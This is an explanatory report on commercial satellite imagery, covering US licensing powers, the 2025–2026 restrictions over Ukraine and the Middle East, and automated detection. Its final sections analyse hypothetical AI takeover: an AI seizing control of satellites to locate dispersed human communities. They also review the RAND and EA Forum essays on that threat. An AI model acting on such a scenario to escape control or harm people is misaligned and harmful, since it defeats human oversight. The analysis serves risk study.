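Users confirmed on 12 March that their access was returning, a day after talks between the two countries ended the restrictions on military aid (Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025)). The suspension lasted about five days counting from its official confirmation, or about a week if it began with the intelligence freeze.

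Neither statement suggested that Maxar had stopped photographing Ukraine. Vantor's ten current satellites would have about 50 daylight opportunities in five days to photograph a site at 50° north, roughly Kyiv's latitude, according to the earlier estimate. The suspended users could not have opened any of the resulting pictures through GEGD.

Ukraine may have had other ways to get the images. In a statement carried by Arab News, Maxar said it had contracts with dozens of allied and partner nations, each of which decides how to use and share its images. An ally with its own contract could presumably have passed images to Ukraine, though this would have taken longer and the ally would have chosen what to order.

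### From an order to a picture

When a customer orders a sharp picture, the operator weighs that order against all the others and decides which satellite will point where. A ground station transmits the schedule to the satellite, and the same station or another later receives the picture. The operator then releases it to the customer's account.

An ordinary customer chooses a target but does not steer the satellite, and may have to wait behind customers who have paid for priority. Planet Labs announced in November 2026 that a European defence and intelligence customer had expanded a one-year contract for both the daily scan and tasking (requests for images of chosen targets), but Planet still decides where the satellites point.

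Other buyers get more control. European Space Imaging receives Vantor's images directly at its own ground station, and BlackSky and ICEYE sell whole satellites to governments. A buyer's control over a satellite depends on the contract, since the manufacturer may continue to operate it.

The US regulation on private imaging satellites, eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), defines the operator as whoever has the final say over what images to collect and can carry out that decision, even if another company owns the spacecraft or the ground station. The licence also covers hired ground stations and other equipment that the system needs.

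### What US law lets the government restrict

The Secretary of Commerce has the power to license private operators under the U.S. Code's *General licensing authority*, and delegates the work to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, according to NOAA's *About the Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*. The rules apply to anyone who operates a satellite from the United States, and to American citizens and companies wherever they operate. They sort satellite systems into three tiers:

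| Tier | Who already offers equivalent images | Can the government order temporary limits? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operators without a US licence, such as foreign companies | No |
| 2 | Only operators with a US licence | Yes |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes, and it can add further conditions, at first for up to a year |

The Secretary of Commerce imposes temporary limits by issuing a "limited-operations directive", which can restrict what a company photographs, what it releases, or both. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State must first decide that national security or foreign policy requires the limits. While a directive is in force, officials can inspect any part of the company's system immediately, instead of giving the usual notice of at least 48 hours.

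Two other rules apply in every tier. No company may release images of Israel sharper than the level the Secretary has most recently listed as commercially available. If a government asks for unprocessed images of its own territory, the company must offer them on reasonable terms, unless the law or the company's licence forbids it. In March 2025 Ukraine could in principle have used the second rule to ask Maxar for images of its own territory, but not of bases inside Russia. A government building something in secret could also use it to check how much of the site the satellites have recorded.

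The power to issue directives shrinks as foreign competitors improve, because a system moves to a lower tier once they offer equivalent images. Officials compare pixel size, how often and at what time of day the satellites take images, and several other factors. Airbus and Chang Guang run fleets comparable to Vantor's, so some of Vantor's satellites may already be in Tier 1. No foreign company appears to match Planet's daily scan, so Planet is probably in Tier 2 or 3. Both placements are guesses, because the regulation does not list companies by tier.

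### The Middle East in 2026

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in late February 2026, and Iran retaliated against several neighbouring countries. On 6 March Planet told customers it would hold back new images of the Gulf states for 96 hours. The delay did not apply to images of Iran, and Planet did not say whether US officials had asked for it (TRT World (2026)). On 10 March the company extended the delay to two weeks and expanded it to cover the Middle East.

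On 4 April Planet went further and generally stopped releasing new images of the region to customers. According to AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026), Planet told customers that the US government had asked image providers for an "indefinite withhold of imagery". The area included all of Iran, the Gulf states, allied bases and existing conflict zones. Planet would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

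Iran and the six Arab monarchies of the Gulf cover about 4.2 million km², nearly 3% of the Earth's land. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy non-profit, told Space.com that nobody appeared to have restricted images of such a large region before (*'It probably will start a precedent'*).

These holds would have greatly delayed the discovery of a new building site. The wait for Planet's next image is usually just under a day. With a 96-hour hold that starts when the satellite takes the picture, a customer would first see a new site after about five days, and with a two-week hold, after about 15. Under the indefinite hold, most customers would not see it at all.

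The April policy also covered images taken as far back as 9 March. Those taken before about 21 March had already passed the two-week delay, so Planet presumably withdrew some images that customers had been able to open, though it could not withdraw copies they had already downloaded.

Vantor also restricted access but denied that the government had asked it to, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Satellogic limited general sales of images of Iran and added checks on buyers, while European companies met some of the demand (ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*).

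Planet had resumed supplying Middle East images by 5 July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). US attacks on Iran resumed two days later. By the end of November, Planet was again limiting images at the US government's request, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon, which help people assess damage to civilian areas there (Euronews, *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról*, 2026).

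### Why companies agree to a request

Planet said the April restriction was a response to a request, and the government can strongly influence the company even without a directive. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who works with open satellite data, argues in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026) that image companies are sensitive to pressure from Washington because the US government is their main customer. AFP adds that companies restrict images themselves to avoid penalties under their licences. The government can also make requests of Tier 1 companies, which it cannot restrict by directive.

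US officials say they fear that Iran will use the images to target American forces. Samson doubts that withholding them has much effect on the battlefield and thinks it mainly limits what the American public can learn. Reporting on a missile strike in Iran supports her second point. The missile hit a girls' school in Minab on 28 February and killed about 175 people. Journalists concluded from satellite images and videos that it was probably American. According to several news organisations cited by GIJN, a US military investigation later found the United States responsible. Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public data, said a two-week delay makes it harder to establish facts while events are still developing.

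The government may soon rely less on requests. The House Intelligence Committee has formally asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), which relays a New York Times report.

### Delays to free public images

Some newsrooms turned instead to free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites. Internazionale reports that researchers at Oregon State University used Sentinel-1 radar to estimate building damage after an earthquake in Venezuela, and that The Economist applied the same method to Ukraine. Sentinel images are too coarse to replace half-metre-resolution images of a single vehicle or a missile's point of impact.

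The European Union has also delayed some of the free images. On 26 May the United States asked it to hold back Sentinel images of the Gulf region for 24 hours, and the EU Council agreed in a decision dated 13 July (Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026)). The decision covered part of the Gulf of Oman, including shipping routes to the Strait of Hormuz, according to *EU delays release of Copernicus images over Gulf of Oman* (2026), a notice from Ukraine's space centre.

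A day's delay matters much more for ships than for buildings. A ship at 12 knots travels more than 500 km in 24 hours, so an image that old is nearly useless for locating it. For a building site that Sentinel-2 photographs every five days, the delay raises the average wait for a new image only from 2.5 days to 3.5.

Bellingcat compared when the satellites took images with when the images became available, and found that the delays went well beyond the published decision. According to Libnanews' *Satellitenbilder* (2026), it found an extra delay of about 24 hours since 28 March over Gaza, part of the West Bank, Israel and the eastern Mediterranean. It also found restrictions over the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden. The delays began about two months before the American request of 26 May, so that request cannot explain all of them.

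On 5 November the European Commission confirmed that restrictions existed, but did not list the areas or give an end date. By then the EU had removed the July decision from its official journal. Outsiders could measure the delay because the images eventually came out with their capture times, but they cannot check in the same way whether a company has withheld an image permanently.

### What each party can see and stop

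The table combines the US rules with what happened in 2025 and 2026. Its entries for operators also rely on how the chain of control normally works.

| | Customer | Operator | Licensing government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | Images that its contract covers | All images from its own satellites, and all orders for them | Images that it buys, and parts of the system that it inspects |
| Can order | Images of chosen places, if the operator has capacity | Any image that its satellites can take | The same as any customer with such a contract |
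| Can stop | Access for people who use its accounts | Collection, release or access to an account | Collection or release by companies in Tiers 2 and 3 |
| Usually cannot stop | Sales of the same images to others | Images from other operators | Images from operators outside its jurisdiction |

The US government can restrict commercial satellite images both as a regulator and as a customer. When it suspended Ukraine's accounts in 2025, it acted as a customer that had shared its own subscription, so it did not need its licensing powers. The companies that received its requests in 2026 knew that it was both their regulator and their largest customer.

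During a hold on release, the operator has the fullest access to its images. Planet could offer pictures case by case in April 2026 only because it still had them. Its staff could have noticed a new building site in Iran when most customers could not. If collection had been restricted instead, the pictures would never have existed.

US licensing rules do not apply to Chinese operators. The US government has sanctioned one of them, Chang Guang, twice, in 2023 over images for Russia's military and in May 2026 over images that it says enabled Iranian strikes on US forces. Iran may no longer depend only on buying images. More reports in *Nvidia chips trained Chinese satellite AI linked to Iran's attacks* that leaked documents show Iran's Revolutionary Guard bought TEE-01B, a satellite already in orbit. If the purchase gave Iran command of the satellite, neither a US directive nor a suspended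 account could block Iran's access to its images.

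## What an AI in command of these satellites could monitor

Suppose one AI system could schedule every commercial imaging satellite and read every picture that reached the ground. Nobody has that much control today, because operators, customers and governments each hold part of it. But this assumption lets us distinguish the delays that people cause from those that better analysis cannot remove.

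People caused the longest delays in the known cases, such as the 15 months before an analyst recognised the Yumen silo field in Planet's pictures. An AI in command could examine each picture as it arrived and order a sharper one of any place. It would still have to wait for a satellite to pass over a site, and it could not photograph the ground through cloud or record finer detail than the telescope can resolve.

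### Enough computers to examine every picture

The vehicle detector built by Van Etten gives a rough measure of the computing needed. On one graphics processor it examines 600 km² a minute at 3 metres, so one daily pass over all the land would take

149,000,000 / (600 × 60 × 24) ≈ 172

processors running continuously. At half a metre it is ten times slower and would need about 1,725. No fleet collects that much half-metre imagery, however. The 3.5 million km² that Vantor says it can photograph each day would keep only about 41 processors busy at the half-metre speed, or about 110 after allowing for the smaller 30-centimetre pixels.

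Looking for every kind of activity would take more computing than looking for cars. If a general-purpose image model spent one second on each square kilometre of the 3-metre scan, the daily pass would need about 1,725 processors. Processing half-metre images of all the land at the same rate per pixel would take about 62,000. AI companies already run data centres with more processors than that.

These estimates leave out the computing needed to align each picture with earlier ones and correct its colours. Even if that made the total several times larger, computing would not be the main limit on what an AI could monitor with today's satellites.

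### Finding building sites without a list of places

Software already searches wide areas for construction, but the published systems were not designed to find it within days. The best-documented work comes from SMART, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Participants receive only a region and a time period, and their software has to find the images and the building sites.

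*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that first searches images with 10-metre pixels from Landsat, Sentinel-2 and WorldView satellites. It merges all of a sensor's pictures from one year into one to suppress cloud and noise. It then scores every pixel for signs of construction and outlines the high-scoring areas. It discards outlines smaller than 7,200 m², the area of a square 85 metres wide, or larger than 8 km².

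The second stage checks the remaining candidates with images at resolutions of up to 2 metres. The program labels the work at each place as site preparation or active construction and rejects places that show neither. An outside evaluation found that the system's first-stage scores rose over 18 months of retraining, including in regions the team had not used for training.

Because this method merges each year's images into one picture, it is suited to searching an archive. A site that crews started last week would barely affect the picture for the year. *Smartflow* (2025) presents a related model that also uses Planet's images. It uses images from the beginning, middle and end of a period, so it too finds construction in hindsight.

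*Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) proposes a language model that uses several Sentinel-2 pictures of a site to answer questions about the type of construction and how far it has progressed. The model starts from sites that people have already marked, so it could help an AI sort construction sites but not find them.

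An AI might combine these methods with Planet's daily pictures. Nobody seems to have published a test of a program that looks for new construction of any kind, in any landscape, within days, so the estimates below rely on assumed error rates.

### More alarms than sharp pictures

Suppose the program makes one false alarm per 1,000 km² of the daily scan. That would be a good result, since 1,000 km² contains about 110 million 3-metre pixels, but it would still produce 149,000 false alarms a day over all of Earth's land.

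If the AI photographed a 100 km² scene for each alarm, Vantor's stated capacity would allow at most 35,000 pictures a day, and fewer if the satellites had to turn between scattered scenes. BlackSky, Planet and others could add some more. But real changes would also need some of these pictures, including the thousands of small clearings that radar alerts record every day in the Congo Basin.

The AI can check several alarms with one picture if they are close together. False alarms tend to cluster, for example along the edge of a cloud or across a district where farmers have just ploughed. If they came in groups of ten to a 100 km² scene, about 15,000 pictures would cover them all. If they were scattered at random, the AI would need about 142,000 pictures, because the average scene would contain only a tenth of an alarm.

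Waiting for another coarse image removes errors caused by haze or misalignment. If such an error has a 10% chance of recurring in the next clear image, requiring a second detection would cut the 149,000 alarms to about 15,000. But if the program recognises a real site in only half of the clear images that show it, the same rule would reject half of the real sites.

A looser rule would accept a repeat in any of the next three clear pictures. It would keep 88% of the real sites and 27% of the false alarms. That is about 40,000 false alarms a day, still more than Vantor could check. Waiting for a repeat also would not remove false alarms with a lasting cause, such as a dried-up lake. The program would need several years of pictures to learn that the lake dries up every summer.

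### Deciding which alarms to check first

The AI would have to rank the remaining alarms. Weissman, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*, describe software that ranks alerts and schedules the follow-up pictures without a person. A tip in their system is a place, a time and a priority score, and a cue is the order for a picture that follows from it. In their example, which tracks ships, the score is

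s = α · (1 − θ/φ) + (1 − α) / [1 + log(1 + Δ)]

where φ measures how far the ship has strayed from its predicted course and θ is the smallest deviation that raises an alert. Δ is the number of hours ahead for which the software can predict this kind of ship's position with 95% confidence. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the deviation counts compared with the urgency. A deviation of twice the threshold makes the first bracket 0.5, and one of ten times makes it 0.9.

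A picture of the ship is also worth less the later it is taken, because the ship keeps moving. One of their options multiplies the score by exp(−λt), where t is the time since the alert and λ is the rate of decay. At 0.3 per hour, the lowest rate they plot, the value halves every 2.3 hours. A picture of a building site would lose little value if it were taken a day later, so the software could photograph a ship first and the site on a later pass.

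The scheduler then looks for the set of pictures with the highest total value. It can use a satellite only when the target is in view, and it must leave enough time between one satellite's pictures. Image-recognition software examines the pictures, and anything unexpected becomes a new tip.

Weissman and colleagues demonstrated the system in a scenario off the US East Coast, with two SkySats and a Jilin-1 satellite. Ships suit this method because they broadcast their position by radio, which gives the software a course to compare with. Desert has no such signal, so an AI would have to judge what is normal there from earlier pictures. The system does this by reducing each picture to a list of numbers and measuring how much the list differs from the average of past ones. A large difference could mean either a new base or a flood.

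Ranking works only if the coarse picture shows some difference between the important alarms and the rest. A warehouse and a military building of the same size and shape may look identical at 3 metres, in which case no formula could rank one above the other. If the ranking were no better than chance, a real site would have a 23% chance of being photographed that day, since there are 35,000 pictures for 149,000 alarms.

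### How long detection would take

Let c be the chance that a daily pass gets a clear view of a site, and r the chance that the program recognises the new activity in a clear picture. One pass then succeeds with probability c · r. If every day is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n days is

1 − (1 − c · r)ⁿ

The first and third rows of the table use illustrative values. The second uses NASA's figure of 30% for cloudless skies over land. The last uses the figure of about one clear morning view per February in the Amazon, which came from a weather satellite and may be slightly too low for a sharper camera.

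| Conditions | c | r | Detected within 7 days | Detected within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly clear (illustrative) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Average for land | 0.3 | 0.5 | 68% | 99% |
| Cloudy (illustrative) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 30% | 79% |
| Amazon wet season, morning passes | 0.036 | 0.5 | 12% | 42% |

Every row assumes a value for r, because nobody seems to have measured it for new construction in daily 3-metre pictures. The nearest measurement is for moving trucks, which are harder to detect. Based on Van Etten's scores, his program found an estimated 47% of the moving trucks whose streaks he could see at 3 metres. The miss rates of the forest alert systems can't be used to set r, because they describe the outcome after many images and r applies to a single pass.

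In the clear case, an AI would first recognize a new site after an average of 2.9 passes. It could confirm the site about four days after it became large enough to show up, allowing up to a day for delivery and another day or so for a sharp picture, if the alarm reached the front of the queue.

These figures are too optimistic for places where cloud persists. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that weather comes in five-day spells and 30% of them are clear. The chance of at least one clear morning in a week is then 54%, compared with 92% if each day's weather were independent. Even a program that recognised every site it could see would miss nearly half of all the sites in the first week.

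Repeated misses of the same object have a similar effect. An r of 0.5 could mean that the program recognises every site half the time, or that it always recognises half of the sites and never recognises the others, perhaps because those are small or the same colour as the soil. In the second case, even under mostly clear skies, the detected share would reach 50% within a week and stay there. The Amazon clearings that both radar and optical alerts missed suggest that real programs fall somewhere in between.

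Growth has the opposite effect. A clearing 20 metres wide on the first day may be 200 metres wide a month later, and r rises as it grows. The formula therefore probably overstates the chance of detecting a small site in its first days and understates that of detecting a large one by the end of the month.

### Using radar satellites in cloudy regions

By the earlier estimate, ICEYE's 84 satellites could cover about 32 million km² a day in strips with 3-metre detail. Unlike today's customers, an AI in command could ignore everyone else's orders and use all of that capacity to scan, about once every two days, the 59 million km² of the tropics that Flores-Anderson and colleagues studied.

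Cloud would no longer matter much. With three or four passes a week, and the same assumed r of 0.5 on each, the chance of detection within a week would be between 88% and 94%, compared with 30% for the cameras in the cloudy row of the table.

The present radar fleet could do little better than this, because some of its 84 satellites are probably unavailable. The scan would produce about 64 terabytes of finished images a day. Speckle makes things harder to recognize in radar images. The forest alert systems need about three images to confirm a clearing, which would take about a week at this pace.

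### A road, a truck and a few people on foot

New roads and large camps are the easiest of these to find because they stay in place. A road 10 metres wide and 5 km long through forest covers about 5,500 pixels at 3-metre resolution and forms a line that few natural processes would produce. If this raised r to 0.9, a daily scan under average cloud would have an 89% chance of finding the road within a week. The AI could then try as often as it needed to get a sharper picture.

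The purpose of a new site could remain unclear. Rows of new huts, for example, could house miners, soldiers or refugees. Sharp pictures of the vehicles and fences would help, and so would comparing the site with thousands of known ones, which an AI could do far more quickly than a person. But better analysis cannot reveal what the pictures do not show, such as which of China's silos will hold missiles.

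Detecting a single vehicle depends much more on luck. The daily scan does not show individual parked cars. Suppose a truck drives on open roads for an hour a day, at random times. With average cloud and the 47% detection rate, the scan would detect it on about 0.6% of days, or a 4% chance over a week. Even when the scan detected the truck, the AI would know only that some truck had been there.

Sharper pictures show trucks clearly, but following one truck from picture to picture is harder. In the 95 minutes that typically separate two passes at a good latitude, a truck travelling at 80 km/h could reach any point within about 127 km. Covering that circle of about 50,000 km² would take 500 scenes of 100 km² each. Roads would narrow the search, but many similar trucks would be using them. The 15-minute interval that Vantor promises would shrink the circle to about 1,300 km², but only in daylight,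 under clear skies and where the satellites were already pointed.

No commercial camera in these fleets can resolve a few people on foot. From above, a person covers one or two 30-centimetre pixels, about as much as a small bush, and the AI could not recover an outline that the camera never recorded. It might still infer that people were living somewhere from lasting traces, such as a new path, a cultivated plot or a group of shelters.

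### What the satellites already do by themselves

In 2026, companies began moving part of the analysis into orbit. Via Satellite (2026) reports that on 25 March Planet's Pelican-4 photographed the airport at Alice Springs in Australia and used an onboard Nvidia processor to detect aircraft in the picture. According to Planet, the detection ran a few minutes later, and all the first-generation Pelicans carry such processors.

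Planet (2026) reports a "detection accuracy" of 80% and says it is still working to improve precision and recall. It does not say whether the errors were missed aircraft, other things marked as aircraft, or both. Aircraft at a known airport in a dry region are also easy to detect. The event was a demonstration rather than a regular service.

The main benefit of onboard analysis is speed. A picture of 100 km² contains 400 million half-metre pixels, and the satellite may have to wait until it passes a ground station to send it down. A message listing the type and position of each aircraft in it would fit into a few kilobytes. Sending a short message like this instead of the picture could save several hours in the search for a moving ship or truck, but would make little difference for a building site that stays in place for months.

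Satellogic has the most ambitious plan for combining onboard analysis with automatic tasking. In *Introducing Merlin*, its founder Kargieman (2026) says customers now monitor hundreds or thousands of chosen sites, and expects the new Merlin satellites to extend this to millions. Users would ask "What changed today?" instead of requesting pictures of a place.

Satellogic launched the first Merlin on 1 October, together with three of its sharper NewSats (Satellogic, 2026). Besides scanning all land daily at about 1 metre, Merlin is designed to analyse the pictures on board and send out alerts within 30 minutes. It is also meant to direct the NewSats by radio to take half-metre pictures of what it finds, without waiting for a ground station.

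None of this was in service in early October 2026. Satellogic expected to begin testing the camera in mid-October and was aiming for full capacity in the second half of 2027. In March, Kargieman had given the date for full capacity as the first half of 2027. In slides from March, hosted by NASA, Satellogic (2026) lists "automated tip and cue functionality" for its constellation but places daily monitoring of broad areas in the future.

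The stated strip width of 170 km makes daily coverage plausible with a small fleet: about 16 Merlins, by the formula that gives 82 SuperDoves for the equator. Analysing everything on board looks harder. Over land, each satellite would record about 1.2 billion pixels a second, roughly 300 times as many as Van Etten's program examines on one processor. He did not build his program for speed, and a simpler one could run much faster. A satellite can also catch up while it crosses the ocean or the night side, although the promise of alerts within 30 minutes limits how long it can wait.

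If Merlin works, smaller changes would become recognisable, but clouds would still block the view as often. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the chance of detection within a week from 68% to 89% under average cloud, but only from 12% to 21% during the Amazon's wet season.

Ordering pictures from several fleets at once is already partly automatic. Vantor offers pictures from Satellogic's cameras and Umbra's radars through the same system as its own. It also sells software, Cortex, that lets governments coordinate their own satellites with Vantor's. An AI with enough access to such a system could direct satellites from several companies without a separate connection to each. But customers choose which places to image, and the operators still accept or refuse the orders.

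### Satellite monitoring in arguments about AI catastrophe

A well-known recent dispute about whether AI could kill everyone depends partly on how widely people are spread across the Earth. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report, summarised it in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started with the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and changes to the climate.

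The team concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible. Vermeer writes that the main limitation of the pathogen scenario is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. He says an AI would need four things: the goal of extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support.

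*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, argues that RAND asked the wrong question because those who seize power seldom need to kill everyone. It cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to do anything more. A reader objected that this "moves the goalpost", since RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction.

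Neither Vermeer's article nor the reply discusses satellites, so whether monitoring would weaken the protection that dispersal gives remains open. The estimates above suggest that it would, but only partly. A remote community that built new houses and roads would eventually appear in clear pictures, but a small group that built nothing might never stand out. An AI might also find a place without being able to act there.

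Vermeer's fourth requirement applies to the satellites themselves. Planet's Doves are short-lived, so the daily scan would develop gaps unless somebody kept building and launching replacements. The Observatory argues that an AI could first take control and then wait. If so, a delay of some weeks in finding a new settlement would hardly matter, but the AI would have to keep the factories and launch sites running.

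*AI takeover using space assets*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a superintelligent AI that has taken over hundreds of commercial satellites. The essay argues that such an AI could combine ordinary pictures with radar, radio signals and measurements of many narrow bands of colour, and over months infer activities that people believe are secret.

The essay estimates that 500 satellites at 500 km, each recording a strip 20 km wide, would pass over a point on the equator every 6.3 hours on average. The arithmetic holds if only daylight passes count. At about 15 orbits a day each, the satellites would record strips with a combined width of 152,000 km along the 40,000 km equator, or 3.8 pictures of each point a day. But this assumes that every satellite records whenever it is over sunlit ground and that no strips overlap. Satellites that take sharp pictures record narrower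 strips and spend much of their time turning, while most of the satellites with strips wider than 20 km are Planet's Doves, whose pictures are coarse.

The essay also assumes that cloud leaves about 40% of the surface visible on any pass. That gives about 1.5 clear pictures a day, fewer than the "few times per day" the essay claims for most of the Earth. Many of the satellites pass over in the morning, so the pictures would be less useful for following movement than an even interval of 6.3 hours suggests.

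Two of its other suggestions go beyond what the sensors can do. One is that geostationary satellites could monitor a person continuously, but from that height even 3-metre detail would need a mirror 8 metres across. The other is that infrared sensors could detect how many people are inside a building. A thermal camera in orbit measures the temperature of the roof, which might show that someone has turned on the heating but not how many people are inside.

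However, the essay agrees with the estimates here on the main limits. It accepts that satellite pictures cannot identify a person by their face, and that satellites alone are of very little use for following individuals. It concludes that an AI with only satellites could disrupt and coerce but could not keep control. Governments could trace the hijacked satellites to their ground stations and shut the stations down or repair them, as happened within days after Russian hackers attacked the satellite operator Viasat. The AI would then lose its pictures and be unable to order new ones.
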